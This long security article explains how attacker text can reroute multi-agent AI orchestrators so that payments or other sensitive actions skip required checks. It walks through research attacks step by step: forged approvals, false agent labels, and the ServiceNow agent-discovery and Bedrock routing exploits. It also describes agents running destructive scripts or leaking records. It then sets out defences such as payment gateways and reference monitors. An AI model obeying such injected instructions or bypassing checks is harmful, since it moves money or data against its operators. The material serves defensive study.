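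In Anthropic's Claude Code, Opus 5 gave the forged answer to 1 of 180 questions when it read the folder itself, and to 75 when it relied on a specialist agent running the cheaper Haiku 4.5. In OpenAI's Codex, tested with a different forgery, GPT-5.6 Sol gave no forged answers alone and 44 when it relied on the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra. When the specialist agents were as strong as the orchestrator, there were no forged answers in Claude Code and 1 in Codex. Some other forgeries fooled GPT-5.6 Sol even when it read the files itself, so these gaps apply only to forgeries that a strong model would catch.

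Part of the explanation is that Haiku 4.5's reports often omitted the warning. Opus 5 pointed out the missing reference line in all 180 runs when it read the files itself, but Haiku 4.5's reports mentioned it in only 96. The orchestrator still accepted the forged answer in 21 of those 96 runs. In a separate comparison by Wang and Mannby, models accepted the same false report in 85% of runs when it came as the result of a call to a specialist agent, and in 46% when it came as a message from a peer. Orchestrators may therefore trust a report partly because of how it arrives.

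Wang and Mannby found that explicit instructions addressed to automated readers failed wherever they tried them. If this holds more widely, an attacker who wants a current orchestrator to skip the compliance agent may do better with a false record of approval than with an order to skip it. But their experiment measured wrong answers, not whether the orchestrator changed its route.

### Agent descriptions

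Until an orchestrator has called an agent, its main information about that agent is a short description, such as "sends emails" or "runs database queries". In the invoice assistant, the company's developers write all of these descriptions. In more open systems, agents publish their own descriptions for other agents to find, so the people who run an outside agent also control its description.

Suppose the company adds an outside agent to handle supplier disputes, and the agent's description also claims that it approves payments. The orchestrator might send a payment there for approval and treat the reply as the compliance verdict. The plan would still appear to include an approval step, so a reviewer could easily miss the substitution. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which forged descriptions changed which agent an orchestrator chose.

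### Displayed names and brands

An agent's name can affect whether it is chosen, even when its description stays the same. In September 2026, Mao and colleagues tested this with eight orchestrators, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in three harnesses, the programs that connect an orchestrator to its agents and tools. In each of 1,890 tasks, the orchestrator could choose among four specialist agents, one of which secretly had a harmful goal. The orchestrator couldn't change files itself, so it had to give that work to one of the four.

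Depending on the task, the list of agents showed each agent's model name, its capability tier ("frontier" or "efficient"), or whether it belonged to the same model family as the orchestrator. Some tasks hid these labels, and others showed false ones. The results below are for the eight orchestrators in OpenCode, one of the harnesses.

| Outcome for the harmful agent | Label | Label true | Label false |
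|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator calls it first | Capability tier | 12.3% | 33.9% |
| The orchestrator calls it first | Model name | 21.9% | 33.5% |
| The orchestrator obtains its answer | Model family | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| Its answer determines what the system does | Model family | 18.1% | 25.3% |

False family labels raised the share of tasks in which the orchestrator received a response from the harmful agent by 49 percentage points, but the share in which that agent determined the action rose by only 7 points. Much of the effect on routing therefore did not carry over to the system's actions.

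The experiment's design makes it hard to attribute these differences to the labels alone. Each scenario has 63 tasks, exactly enough for one per combination of seven label settings, three harmful goals and three rules on how many agents to consult. Each combination is therefore tested with only one of the four possible sets of models behind the labels. When the label changes, the models may change too, as they do in the paper's side-by-side examples.

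Mao and colleagues also tested remedies with one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3. Proving to the orchestrator that the labels were genuine raised the end-of-task harm score in all three harnesses. A genuine label identifies the model, but that model may still have received malicious instructions. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, although the harm score rose slightly in two of the three harnesses.

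### Runs with no independent verifier

Some of Mao and colleagues' published runs come close to a skipped check. In one, the user asked the system to install an add-on from an archive. An agent from the orchestrator's own model family, labeled as an outsider, only searched the folders. An outside agent, labeled as a member of that family, got permission to install the add-on. The orchestrator assigned no independent verifier before or after the installation, and the untrusted add-on stayed on the system.

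In a run with another harness, OpenClaw, the user asked the system to free disk space. The orchestrator gave the whole job to an agent that the list falsely described as a frontier model. This agent ran a script containing destructive commands, and the orchestrator accepted its report without consulting any other agent.

Three other published runs also had false labels and no independent verifier. None of the five comes with a matching run under true labels, so they don't show whether the false labels led the orchestrator to leave out a verifier. Its instructions also allowed this, since they set only how many agents it had to consult.

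Across all tasks, including those with true and hidden labels, an independent check preceded the action in 46.8% of cases in OpenCode, 37.0% in the Pi harness and 19.0% in OpenClaw. An orchestrator that is allowed to decide whether to verify will often skip verification even if nobody has tampered with the labels.

### From a changed call to a skipped check

None of these experiments measured how often an attacker can make an orchestrator skip a required check. Triedman and colleagues counted runs in which the attacker's code ran, and their AutoGen teams had no checking agent. Naik and colleagues counted leaks in a system whose only check was access control, which the attack did not need to bypass. Mao and colleagues recorded whether verification took place, but their orchestrators were not required to arrange it. Measuring skipped checks would require a system instructed to run the check,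 injected text aimed at that step, and a count of sensitive actions that went ahead without it.

How far the results apply to a skipped check depends on which routes the software permits. In the simplest version of the invoice assistant, the attacker would only need to add a call to the payment agent before the compliance agent runs, like the extra call to the email agent in Naik and colleagues' experiment. The compliance agent could still refuse the payment afterwards, but the money would already have been sent. In Mao and colleagues' tasks, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases after a dangerous action was completed.

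If only the compliance agent can hand over to the payment agent, that extra call can't happen. This restriction wouldn't stop an attack like Triedman and colleagues' if a code agent could read the bank credential, whether a model chose that agent or it ran in a fixed order.

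## How a changed route leaves a check out

A changed route can get a sensitive action past a check in at least seven ways. In the table, "observed" means researchers made a running system behave this way. "Partly observed" means they produced part of the sequence but did not show that a required check then failed to run. "Reasoned" means the behavior follows from how these systems work, but only similar cases support it.

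| Form | In the invoice assistant | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Work goes to an agent that has the ability but not the check | A refunds agent pays the invoice | Observed in a test system |
| An agent recruits a stronger one directly | The reader hands a payment straight to the payment agent | Observed in a commercial product |
| The task ends before the check | The run stops after a change of bank details but before compliance reviews it | Reasoned |
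| The orchestrator accepts a claim of approval | The invoice mentions a compliance approval that never happened | Partly observed |
| The action splits into parts below a limit | A payment of 9,000 euros becomes two of 4,500, so nobody calls the human approver | Reasoned |
| The details change after the check | Compliance approves one account number and the money goes to another | Reasoned |
| An error leads to an unchecked fallback | The compliance agent times out and the payment goes ahead | Partly observed |

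### An agent with the ability but not the check

Suppose the company adds a refunds agent, which returns overpayments to customers. It can use the bank tool, but the developers never connected it to the compliance rules because refunds are usually small. An attacker could put text in an invoice describing the amount due as an overpayment. If the orchestrator gives the task to the refunds agent, the attacker gets the money without the compliance agent checking the request.

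Paul and Nandy report a 32% success rate for routing manipulation of this kind. In their threat model, the attacker's goal is to make at least one agent act outside its intended scope, which includes bypassing compliance checks, leaking data or corrupting output, so the 32% is not a rate of skipped checks. Attacks on the orchestrator succeeded 28% of the time overall, slightly less often than attacks through messages between agents (31%). Paul and Nandy still rate orchestrator attacks as the most damaging because compromising one agent can make the whole system fail.

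One of their message attacks, "context window pollution", mentions no other agent but could still lead to a skipped check. An agent sends replies so long that the receiver's instructions drop out of its context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. If the rule about calling compliance exists only in the orchestrator's instructions, a long enough reply from the reader could push that rule out.

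### Recruiting a stronger agent: the ServiceNow case

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage IT requests and other internal work, and Now Assist is its set of AI features. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni published an article describing how Aaron Costello, then its head of security research, got a harmless Now Assist agent to recruit a more powerful one. The article also promotes AgentGuard, a product AppOmni sells to monitor Now Assist agents for this behaviour.

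Now Assist agents can find and call each other without a developer placing them in the same workflow. This feature, agent discovery, depends on three conditions, all of which the default settings met:

- The language model has to support discovery. Both of the models on offer did.
- The agents have to be on the same team. Agents that a company deploys to the same chat channel join one team automatically.
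- The agents have to be "discoverable", which they are by default once published.

(AppOmni gives ServiceNow's own model as the default, while ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* gives Azure OpenAI. It makes no difference here.)

Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One read IT tickets and summarised them. The other could read, create and update records in a large group of tables. He also created a user with few privileges, who could open tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. The attack then went as follows:

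1. The low-privileged user opened a ticket and planted an instruction in its description.
2. The administrator asked the first agent to deal with the ticket.
3. The agent read the instruction, which called for a change to a record, and the system looked for a teammate that could make it.
4. The system copied the description of a confidential ticket into the attacker's own ticket.
5. The attacker opened that ticket and read the copy.

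ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was enabled throughout. In other tests, more complex instructions led an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role. Where the system could send email, Costello also used it to send the contents of records to outside recipients.

The agents ran with the administrator's privileges because, by default, Now Assist agents use the privileges of whoever starts the conversation, not those of the person who wrote the text they read. ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* presents this as a benefit, since running tools as the logged-in user makes actions easier to trace. In this attack, the actions would presumably be traced to the administrator. Access control allowed the copy because the administrator was authorized to read one ticket and edit the other, which makes this a clear example of a confused deputy.

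The case is strong evidence that agents can recruit each other on an attacker's behalf, but weaker evidence that recruitment skips a check. Costello's system had no checking agent. Access control ran but used the wrong person's permissions, and the injection protection ran but didn't stop the attack. The missing check was a person's approval, since AppOmni found that these attacks worked only when the tools could run without supervision. If the invoice assistant used agent discovery, it would be open to a worse attack. Its reader, which opens files from strangers, could recruit the payment agent directly, and the orchestrator's instructions about compliance would never be used.

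ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended. The Hacker News reported that the company updated its documentation to explain the risk more clearly, but according to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*, it did not plan to change the product. ServiceNow's reply has some merit, because discovery worked as designed and administrators can restrict it. But AppOmni also found that most users, and even administrators, don't know that the components behind discovery exist, so few will restrict it.

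AppOmni recommends four measures:

- Run tools that change records or send email in supervised mode, so that a person reviews each action first.
- Keep the property sn_aia.enable_usecase_tool_execution_mode_override set to false. When it is true, an agent with even one autonomous tool runs all its tools autonomously, including those that an administrator had marked as supervised. ServiceNow's default is false.
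- Put agents on separate teams, each with only the agents that one task needs.
- Monitor for actions that don't fit the original request.

Supervised mode is the control closest to the action. Putting agents in separate teams limits the damage, but AppOmni concedes that an injected instruction can still use whatever the agents still on the same team can do. ServiceNow's *Important considerations for using Now Assist for IT Service Management* also describes role masking, which limits an agent's roles and privileges while it runs. Masking could have kept Costello's agents from using the administrator's full access.

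The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products hosted at MIT, classes the finding as risk research, not an incident. In October 2025, ServiceNow patched a separate vulnerability in Now Assist AI Agents and a related component. CyberScoop reported that ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone had exploited that flaw before the fix. A company that installed the patch still has to review its discovery settings.

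### Early stops and false approvals

An early stop helps an attacker when the action comes before the check. Suppose the ledger agent updates a supplier's bank details as soon as a change-of-account notice arrives, and the compliance agent reviews these changes at the end of the run. If text in the notice leads the orchestrator to mark the request complete, the run ends before the review and the new account number stays in the database. The attacker can then send a fake invoice in the supplier's name, and the account number on it will match the record when the compliance agent checks it.

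The nearest real example is the skipped reviewer in the OpenAIWorkshop project, a bug that needed no attacker.

A false claim of approval works differently, because it gives the orchestrator reason to think the check has already happened. In one run by Mao and colleagues, an agent added notes to an untrusted source file and checked the result without running it. The orchestrator asked another of its agents to verify the work. That agent ran the file, approved it and described running it as the stronger form of verification. The orchestrator accepted the bad approval and adopted this account, even though the record of the run contradicted the claim that it was safe. The file turned out to be harmless.

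The verification step took place in that run and was itself the unsafe action, so the run doesn't show an orchestrator skipping a check because of a false approval. Wang and Mannby's orchestrators accepted forged records that a specialist agent passed on, but they had no check to skip. An invoice assistant that accepts the text "compliance has approved this" as an approval combines the two weaknesses.

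### Split payments and changed details

A 9,000-euro invoice might contain a request to pay in two instalments of 4,500. If the orchestrator gives the payment agent two separate instructions, each payment is below the 5,000-euro limit, so neither is held for a person's approval. The compliance agent may run both times, and the bank tool applies its rule correctly, because the rule covers single payments. An attacker could also send two invoices, which requires no injection.

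Microsoft's red team used the same principle to reach harmful results through steps that each looked too small to review. Limits on repetition are unlikely to help. ServiceNow's default limit is seven consecutive uses of the same tool by an agent, presumably to catch loops, and two payments are well within that. To catch them, the limit would have to apply to the total amount paid.

The log can look normal even when the details change after the check. Suppose that after the compliance agent approves a payment, the reader agent opens a second attachment that "corrects" the account number, and the orchestrator puts the new number in its instruction to the payment agent. The log shows an approval followed by a payment, but nobody checked the payment to the new account. An approval record that included the original account number would reveal the change.

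*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* describes services that alter a model's response on its way back. They exploit a similar gap, because a safety check at the model provider would cover only the original response. This attack involves neither an orchestrator nor prompt injection, so it supports only the general point that a check doesn't cover later changes.

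### Errors and unchecked fallbacks

If the compliance agent's model times out, the orchestrator might try again, ask the employee, give up or carry on without an approval. An attacker who wants it to carry on could plant a fake error or cause a real one, perhaps with an attachment too large for the compliance agent to process. Fake errors planted by Triedman and colleagues did send tasks to an agent that ran the attacker's code, but the AutoGen teams they tested had no checking agent on the original route.

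How a product handles failure affects how likely this is. ServiceNow's *Configuring Now Assist AI agents* distinguishes interactive from non-interactive agents. Interactive agents ask the user for information when the normal process fails. Non-interactive agents don't ask at any fallback stage, but work from an adjusted prompt and display a message if the execution fails. If the invoice assistant were non-interactive, no employee would get the chance to notice that the compliance agent was down.

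ServiceNow also encourages developers to write informative error messages, because they give an agent a chance to reflect and explore other options. This is good advice for a database search that returns nothing, but bad advice for a refusal from the compliance agent, because another option might be an agent that doesn't refuse. The orchestrator's code should distinguish both a check that failed to run and a check that returned a refusal from ordinary errors, and should not try another route in either case.

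Guardrails can also fail to run. A separate guardrails library from OpenAI has an option that raises an error when a guardrail doesn't execute properly. With the option off, the run presumably continues as if the guardrail had found nothing. For agents that do cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends failing closed, so that the action doesn't happen if the review times out or is unavailable. The same rule would suit payments, though each outage of the compliance agent would then delay the company's bill payments.

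### Guardrails that belong to an agent

Many frameworks let developers attach a guardrail to an agent, even when it is an action that needs checking. The guardrail then protects only the routes that put that agent in the position that triggers the guardrail.

OpenAI's Agents SDK runs input guardrails only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the last. A hand-off can therefore skip the receiving agent's input guardrails and the sending agent's output guardrails.

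Suppose a developer writes the compliance rules as an input guardrail on the payment agent. The rules work in a test that sends requests directly to that agent. In production, every task starts with the orchestrator, so the guardrail never runs. The table shows what happens with other guardrail placements when the orchestrator hands a payment to the payment agent, which then sends the final reply.

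| Where the developer puts the rules | What happens |
|---|---|
| Input guardrail on the payment agent | It doesn't run |
| Output guardrail on the orchestrator | It doesn't run |
| Output guardrail on the payment agent | It runs after the money has gone |
| Tool guardrail on the bank tool | It runs before each call to the bank tool |
| Approval requirement on the bank tool | The run pauses before the payment |

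Even an input guardrail on the first agent can trigger too late. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the JavaScript version of the kit runs input guardrails alongside the agent by default to save time, so the agent may already have used tools when a guardrail triggers. Developers can make the agent wait for the guardrail to finish by setting `runInParallel` to false.

Tool guardrails run on every call, but only for function tools, which developers define in their own code. They don't run for tools that OpenAI hosts or for the built-in tools that operate a computer, run shell commands and apply patches to files. An agent that can read the bank credential and run shell commands could make a payment without triggering the guardrail on the bank tool.

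A tool guardrail can respond to a bad call by stopping the run with an error, or by skipping the call and returning a message. Skipping the call keeps the system working but lets the model try another route, so stopping the run is safer for a refused payment.

When a tool call needs human approval, the developer's own application approves or rejects it. OpenAI's sample code approves every pending call in a loop without asking anyone, which is fine as an illustration. If a developer copied it unchanged, the log would show approvals that no person had given. OpenAI also warns that applications built with the kit don't inherit the automatic reviewer in Codex, its coding agent, so a team that moves from Codex to the kit has to add its own.

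ServiceNow's guardrail feature, Now Assist Guardian, has a comparable gap. It doesn't run on tools that agents reach through MCP (Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models) unless an administrator turns that check on. In the invoice assistant, replacing a built-in bank tool with one connected through MCP could remove a check even though every agent and instruction stayed the same.

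### Amazon Bedrock's router

Amazon Bedrock Agents, an AWS cloud service, has a mode in which some requests never reach the orchestrator, called the supervisor. In the ordinary supervisor mode, the supervisor handles every request. In "supervisor with routing" mode, each request goes first to a lightweight router, which sends simple requests directly to the most suitable specialist agent and only complex or ambiguous ones to the supervisor. The specialist agent replies to the user itself.

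If the invoice assistant used routing mode and kept the compliance rule in the supervisor's instructions, a short request to pay one named invoice might go straight to the payment agent, even without an attacker. Guardrails could have the same problem. AWS's *Use multi-agent collaboration with Amazon Bedrock Agents* describes each agent, including the supervisor, as having its own tools and guardrails. A guardrail configured only on the supervisor may therefore not cover requests the router sends to other agents.

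Routers can also misdirect requests without an attack. In *Avoiding Incorrect Routing in Bedrock Multi-Agent Collaboration*, a question on AWS's support forum, a developer describes a system with one agent for adding items and another for viewing them. Right after an item was added, the system sometimes sent a request to view items to the adding agent, which replied that it couldn't do that. The mistake was harmless because the adding agent lacked the ability, but a refunds agent with the bank tool could carry out a refund request sent to it by mistake.

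Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* tested both modes with direct injection. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products that protect AI systems. The test application was an AWS sample for managing energy use, with a supervisor and three specialist agents, all running on Amazon's Nova Premier model. The attacker was a legitimate user of the chat interface. Bedrock's guardrails and its pre-processing step, which screens requests before the agents work on them, were off.

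The attack had four stages: find out which mode the application used, discover the specialist agents, deliver an instruction to one of them, and get that agent to act on it. In routing mode, the attacker could choose whether a request went through the supervisor. A request that clearly belonged to one specialist went directly to that agent, while one too broad for any specialist went to the supervisor. If the supervisor had been responsible for a check, a request sent directly to a specialist would have skipped it.

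Unit 42 then demonstrated three attacks. In supervisor mode, one specialist revealed a paraphrase of its instructions. In routing mode, another listed its tools with their inputs and outputs. The third attack, in supervisor mode, made the solar panel agent open a fraudulent support ticket that requested a refund and free credits. The agent was supposed to open tickets only for solar panel problems that it couldn't resolve automatically.

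The fraudulent ticket went through the supervisor, which passed the attacker's instruction to the specialist. Sending every request through an orchestrator therefore adds a check only if the orchestrator, or something it reliably calls, can refuse it. The study demonstrates attacks on one sample application and one model, so we can't use it to estimate how often such attacks would succeed elsewhere.

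Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself, and turning on Bedrock's guardrail against prompt attacks stopped all of the attacks. But a legitimate request to pay an invoice can also happen to take the short route. A filter for attacks won't catch it because it contains no attack, so the payment step needs its own check.

### Checks at the gateway or across the workflow

AWS closed Bedrock Agents to new customers on 30 July 2026 and renamed it Bedrock Agents Classic, though existing customers can still use it. In the older service, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, developers attach guardrails and policies to the agent. Its replacement, AgentCore, enforces them at a gateway between the agents and their tools. Like the payment gateway in the invoice assistant, this gateway works only if the agents have no other way to reach a tool.

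Moving to AgentCore can also remove a check. Its ready-made setup doesn't directly reproduce the separate pre-processing prompt, one of the two defences that Unit 42 recommends for these attacks. AWS calls routing mode "not straightforward today", and full multi-agent collaboration needs custom code. A company that moves its assistant should therefore redraw the map of routes and repeat the deletion test, even if the new agents have the same names and instructions.

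In Agent Studio, from the data software company Cloudera, developers instead define guardrails for the whole workflow. These intercept prompts, tool calls and model outputs, according to Cloudera's *Guardrails in Agent Studio*. They can block a request, mask sensitive data or run the developer's own Python code, so a company could write its payment rules there. A hand-off between agents in the same workflow shouldn't avoid these guardrails. But they sit between the workflow and the language model, so they may not cover a scheduled job that calls the bank directly, or a program that an agent has already started.

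## Placing a check in front of every sensitive action

Every payment has to reach the bank before any money moves, whether it comes from a retry, a scheduled job or a task that an attacker has diverted to the wrong agent. A check at that point applies to all of them, including payments that arrive by routes nobody mapped.

### Complete mediation and the reference monitor

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), called this principle complete mediation. It requires a system to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. In an agent system, that includes the retries and resumed runs that developers tend to leave out of their diagrams. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.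 An orchestrator that proceeds because it finds "compliance has approved this" in its conversation is relying on a remembered result, which an attacker may have written.

Two of their other principles affect how to build the check. Under "fail-safe defaults", a system blocks every action that no rule permits. "Economy of mechanism" means keeping the design as small and simple as possible.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described the reference monitor, a component that could do the checking. It must run on every access, the programs it controls must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

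The compliance agent meets none of these conditions. It runs only when the orchestrator calls it, text in an invoice can change how it behaves, and nobody can test a language model on every possible input. Its assessment can still be useful, but a payment shouldn't depend on it alone. A short program that checks each payment before it reaches the bank can meet all three, provided no agent can reach the bank any other way.

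Whether that is true depends on how the company sets up the system, and good code can't guarantee it. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) acknowledges this about ARM, the Agentic Reference Monitor, a program of about 910 lines that sits between an agent and its tools and evaluates each call before forwarding it. If a developer later connects one tool directly to the agent, calls to that tool will bypass ARM, even though ARM will keep checking calls to the others.

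### Five places to put a check

An orchestrated system makes decisions at five points where a developer could add a check.

| Decision point | What a check there can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the next agent | The chosen agent and the steps completed so far | What that agent will do, or which amount and account it will use |
| Hand-off | The sender, the receiver and the instruction | Whether the receiver will follow the instruction, or what else it will read first |
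| Tool call | The exact action, such as the amount and account number | Why the agent wants the action, or what a script does once it is running |
| Acceptance of a result | The reply, which code can compare with the company's records | Actions that the reply doesn't mention |
| Stopping | Which of the required steps have run | Anything about a run that crashes before it reaches this point |

The tool call is the one point that must always have a check. Every payment requires a request to the bank, even when a scheduled job starts the payment agent and there is no hand-off. The request also contains the final amount and account number, which may differ from those in the orchestrator's instruction. Checks on results and on stopping come too late to prevent a payment, though they may help someone recover the money.

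The other four points are still worth checking because some problems don't show up in a tool call. If an attacker gets the assistant to stop before it reports a suspicious invoice, no sensitive action takes place, so only a check on stopping would catch the missing report. If a specialist agent returns a false answer and the orchestrator passes it to the employee, the harm is in the text, and a check on the result has the best chance of catching it.

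A check on tool calls can also miss what happens inside a tool. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives the example of a tool called validate_patch, which confirms that a software patch is well formed and then deletes a system file that stores group passwords. The tool's name, arguments and output all look harmless. For the same reason, a check on the payment agent's bank tool wouldn't detect a transfer sent by a script that the code agent had written.

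The check therefore has to be at the point where the action takes effect. For a payment, this is wherever the software uses the bank credential. Accessing files and opening network connections often require no special credential, so the check for these has to be in the operating system or at the edge of the virtual machine that runs the agents.

### Building a payment gateway

In the invoice assistant, a gateway can check every payment. The company can build it in five steps:

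1. Remove the bank credential from every agent, including its environment variables, configuration files and saved state. Then ask the bank for a new credential and cancel the old one, because copies may survive in logs or on the code agent's server.
2. Give the new credential only to the gateway, which should run on a machine where no agent can execute code or change files. If the bank allows it, accept payments only from that machine's network address.
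3. Write the payment rule as code that compares the request with the company's own records.
4. Refuse anything that the rule doesn't explicitly allow, including any request that causes an error.
5. Store the payments already made, so that the rule can consider their total.

The rule might look like this:

```
to pay(order_id, amount, account):

    lock the payment records

    order = look up order_id in the purchasing records
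    if the order is missing or closed: refuse

    supplier = look up the order's supplier
    if the supplier is missing: refuse

    if amount is zero or less: refuse
    if account differs from the supplier's account on record: refuse
    if committed(order) + amount > order total: refuse

    recent = committed(supplier, last 30 days)
    if recent + amount > 5000
       and no person has approved this exact payment: hold

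    add this payment to the committed payments
    unlock the payment records
    send the payment to the bank

if anything fails before the payment is committed: refuse
```

Here "committed" is the total of all payments that the gateway has sent or is about to send. The 1,840-euro invoice from the paper supplier goes through if it matches an open order and the supplier has received no more than 3,160 euros in the past 30 days. The same rule applies whether the request comes from the payment agent, a refunds agent or a scheduled job. A claim of approval in the conversation doesn't help an attacker, because the rule doesn't use the conversation as input.

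Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, show the value of consulting records. They tested an airline customer-service agent with "gates", short pieces of code that examine each proposed change to a booking and the current state of the database. In one task, the user lies about the situation to get a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. The gate reads the booking itself, so the user's story doesn't affect it. The agent handled this task correctly in all 16 runs with the gates and in at most 1 of 16 without them.

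This works only if the attacker can't change the records, so changes to suppliers' bank details need their own rule. For example, the company could require an employee to phone the supplier on a number already on file before anyone changes the account.

The gateway could become a confused deputy, since it has permission to pay and takes requests from agents that read strangers' files. The purchase order limits this risk because an employee created it before the invoice arrived, and the order, not the agent requesting payment, determines who can receive money and how much.

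### Errors and refusals

Step 4 is easy to get wrong when the check itself fails. The gates built by Reddy and colleagues fail open, so if a gate crashes, the system makes the change anyway. This keeps a bug from blocking legitimate changes, but an attacker who could crash the payment rule, perhaps with a malformed account number, would get past it. By contrast, the system in *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) sometimes asks a language model whether an action may proceed, and treats a failed call or an unreadable answer as a refusal. A payment gateway should also refuse when its check fails.

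A refusal can also reveal information. Chinaei describes an agent that tries to read a protected password file, is told that it lacks permission, and then emails an outsider that the file exists. The agent never read the file, so a system that only tracks copied data would not flag the email. For payments, the gateway can send the detailed reason to an employee and give the agent only a general refusal, but an honest agent then has less information to help it correct a mistake.

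### Catching split payments

The rule uses the 30-day total, so it catches a 9,000-euro invoice that an attacker splits into two payments of 4,500 euros. If the supplier has received nothing else in those 30 days, the first payment goes through and the second waits for a person to review it.

Without the lock, if the orchestrator requests both payments at once, two copies of the rule could each read a total of zero and each approve 4,500 euros. A similar problem arises if the bank tool times out after sending the money. The payment should stay in the total until the gateway has confirmed that the bank didn't process it, and a retry should reuse the same payment number so that the bank can recognise a duplicate.

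ARM's limits wouldn't catch the split because they count calls, not money. ARM blocks any tool after 100 calls in a session, and operators can set lower limits.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) uses memory for a different purpose, to track where sensitive data goes. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside website, copies a confidential inventory into the report, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether permits the first upload and blocks the second, because it marked the report as sensitive when the agent copied the inventory into it. A rule that looked at each command separately would have to treat both uploads the same way.

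A cumulative limit creates more work for people. A supplier that sends a legitimate invoice for 1,840 euros every week would reach 5,520 euros in the third week, and every later invoice would also need approval while the 30-day total stayed that high. The company could apply the limit to each order instead, which would still catch one invoice split in two. But a per-order limit would miss an attacker who sent two invoices against different orders.

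### What recent systems achieved

All five systems below were published in 2026. The two tool-level designs check tool calls before they run, and the three system-level designs check what software does to files and the network. The figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

| System | What it checks | Security result | Task success | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
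| ARM (Chinaei) | Every tool call sent through it | Blocked 3 of 3 hand-built attacks | Not measured | Under 1 ms per check |
| Gates (Reddy and colleagues) | Changes to airline bookings | No attack success rate | 29.6% to 42.0% with GPT-4o-mini; 61.2% to 71.6% with GPT-5.2 | No extra model calls; time not reported |
| KAIROS (Hempel and colleagues) | File and network operations leaving a virtual machine | Attack success fell from 47.0% to 2.7% | 82.7% to 85.1% without attacks | 1.9 ms per file operation and 1.2 ms per network request, plus some model calls |
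| AgentBouncer (Joos and Pradel) | Requests to the operating system and the network | Attack success fell from 99.41% to 10.59% | 71.47% to 72.94% without attacks | 47 seconds per task |
| Tether (Sistla and colleagues) | Effects of each command in a disposable copy of the file system | Blocked 344 of 344 attacks within its scope | Not measured; it stopped 4.7% of harmless runs | Not given, though tracing slowed the experiments |

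None of these experiments involved an orchestrator choosing among specialist agents, so they don't directly measure protection against routing manipulation. The argument for using the same methods against it rests on their design. KAIROS treats everything inside the virtual machine as one untrusted unit, so a team of agents placed there would face the same check at the boundary whichever agent acted. Hempel and colleagues didn't test such a team.

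Blocking actions made the airline agent more successful. The benchmark's booking tools carry out any properly formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids, so a forbidden cancellation spoils the final result without causing an error. When a gate blocks the cancellation, the agent receives a reason and can try something else. With GPT-4o-mini, the improvement was 12.4 percentage points, and a repeat with three times as many runs found 12.3. The result with GPT-5.2 is less certain, because Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat it and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points.

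On eight tasks from a retail version of the benchmark, a separate set of gates did not improve the success rate, which fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop could be chance, and Reddy and colleagues attribute it largely to a bug in the gates. The retail tools already enforced many of the rules. A company that controls the code of its bank tool could likewise put the payment rule in that code, as long as nothing else can use the credential.

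ARM has the weakest evidence of the five. It records where each piece of data came from, so it can block an email that is based on text from an untrusted message, even after another tool has reformatted that text. Chinaei tested three scenarios, each designed around a feature that ARM has and the comparison system lacks. ARM also blocks the next tool call after any refusal, in case the agent is leaking what it learned. As written, the published algorithm would count that block as another refusal and block the following call too, and so on. Chinaei accepts that ARM may block harmless calls but doesn't report how often.

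KAIROS can postpone the decision whether to allow an action. It immediately allows an action if the values that control it, such as a recipient's address, come from a source the company trusts and the destination is allowed to receive the data. It holds most other actions while the agent continues working on a temporary copy of the files. Before a held action becomes irreversible, a language model or a person decides whether to release it. The delay can help because, for example, a file that an agent installs may look harmless until it runs and tries to send out a private key.

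The main results for KAIROS come from AgentDojo, a standard prompt injection benchmark. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so Hempel and colleagues passed the tool calls to KAIROS through an adapter. The attack results therefore support KAIROS's decision method, but the claim that it catches every operation at the boundary rests on its design. On a related benchmark, an attacker that rewrote its injections over six rounds succeeded in 8.8% of cases against KAIROS and 52.4% without a defence. On open-ended tasks, KAIROS reduced attack success from 37.8% to 1.7%, but it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 55.5% to 37.1%.

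AgentBouncer allows operations on a permitted list and uses a language model to check the rest. An average task produced 28,167 decisions, of which only 7.8 needed the model. Those calls accounted for much of the increase in time per task, from about 60 to 108 seconds. The added delay could be acceptable for a payment but might be too long for a live conversation with a customer.

It also remembers earlier decisions, the shortcut that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. In one run, the model allowed a harmless command to read a system file and extended the permission to the whole directory. A malicious tool later read another file there without a new check. Of 340 attempted attacks, 36 succeeded, 2 of them because of remembered decisions. A payment gateway makes far fewer decisions, so it can look up the records every time.

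Tether's perfect score covers only attacks that it could fully trace. Sistla and colleagues excluded runs with background processes or database operations, although they found that stricter rules could intercept many of the attacks in those runs. This matters for the invoice assistant, which depends on an accounting database. The researchers also refined the security policy by running it on benchmark traces, so a new set of tasks might produce more errors. Separately, their formal proofs show, for example, that no permitted sequence of actions can send secret data to an outside host, but only if Tether has correctly worked out what each command did.

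### Can rules express intent?

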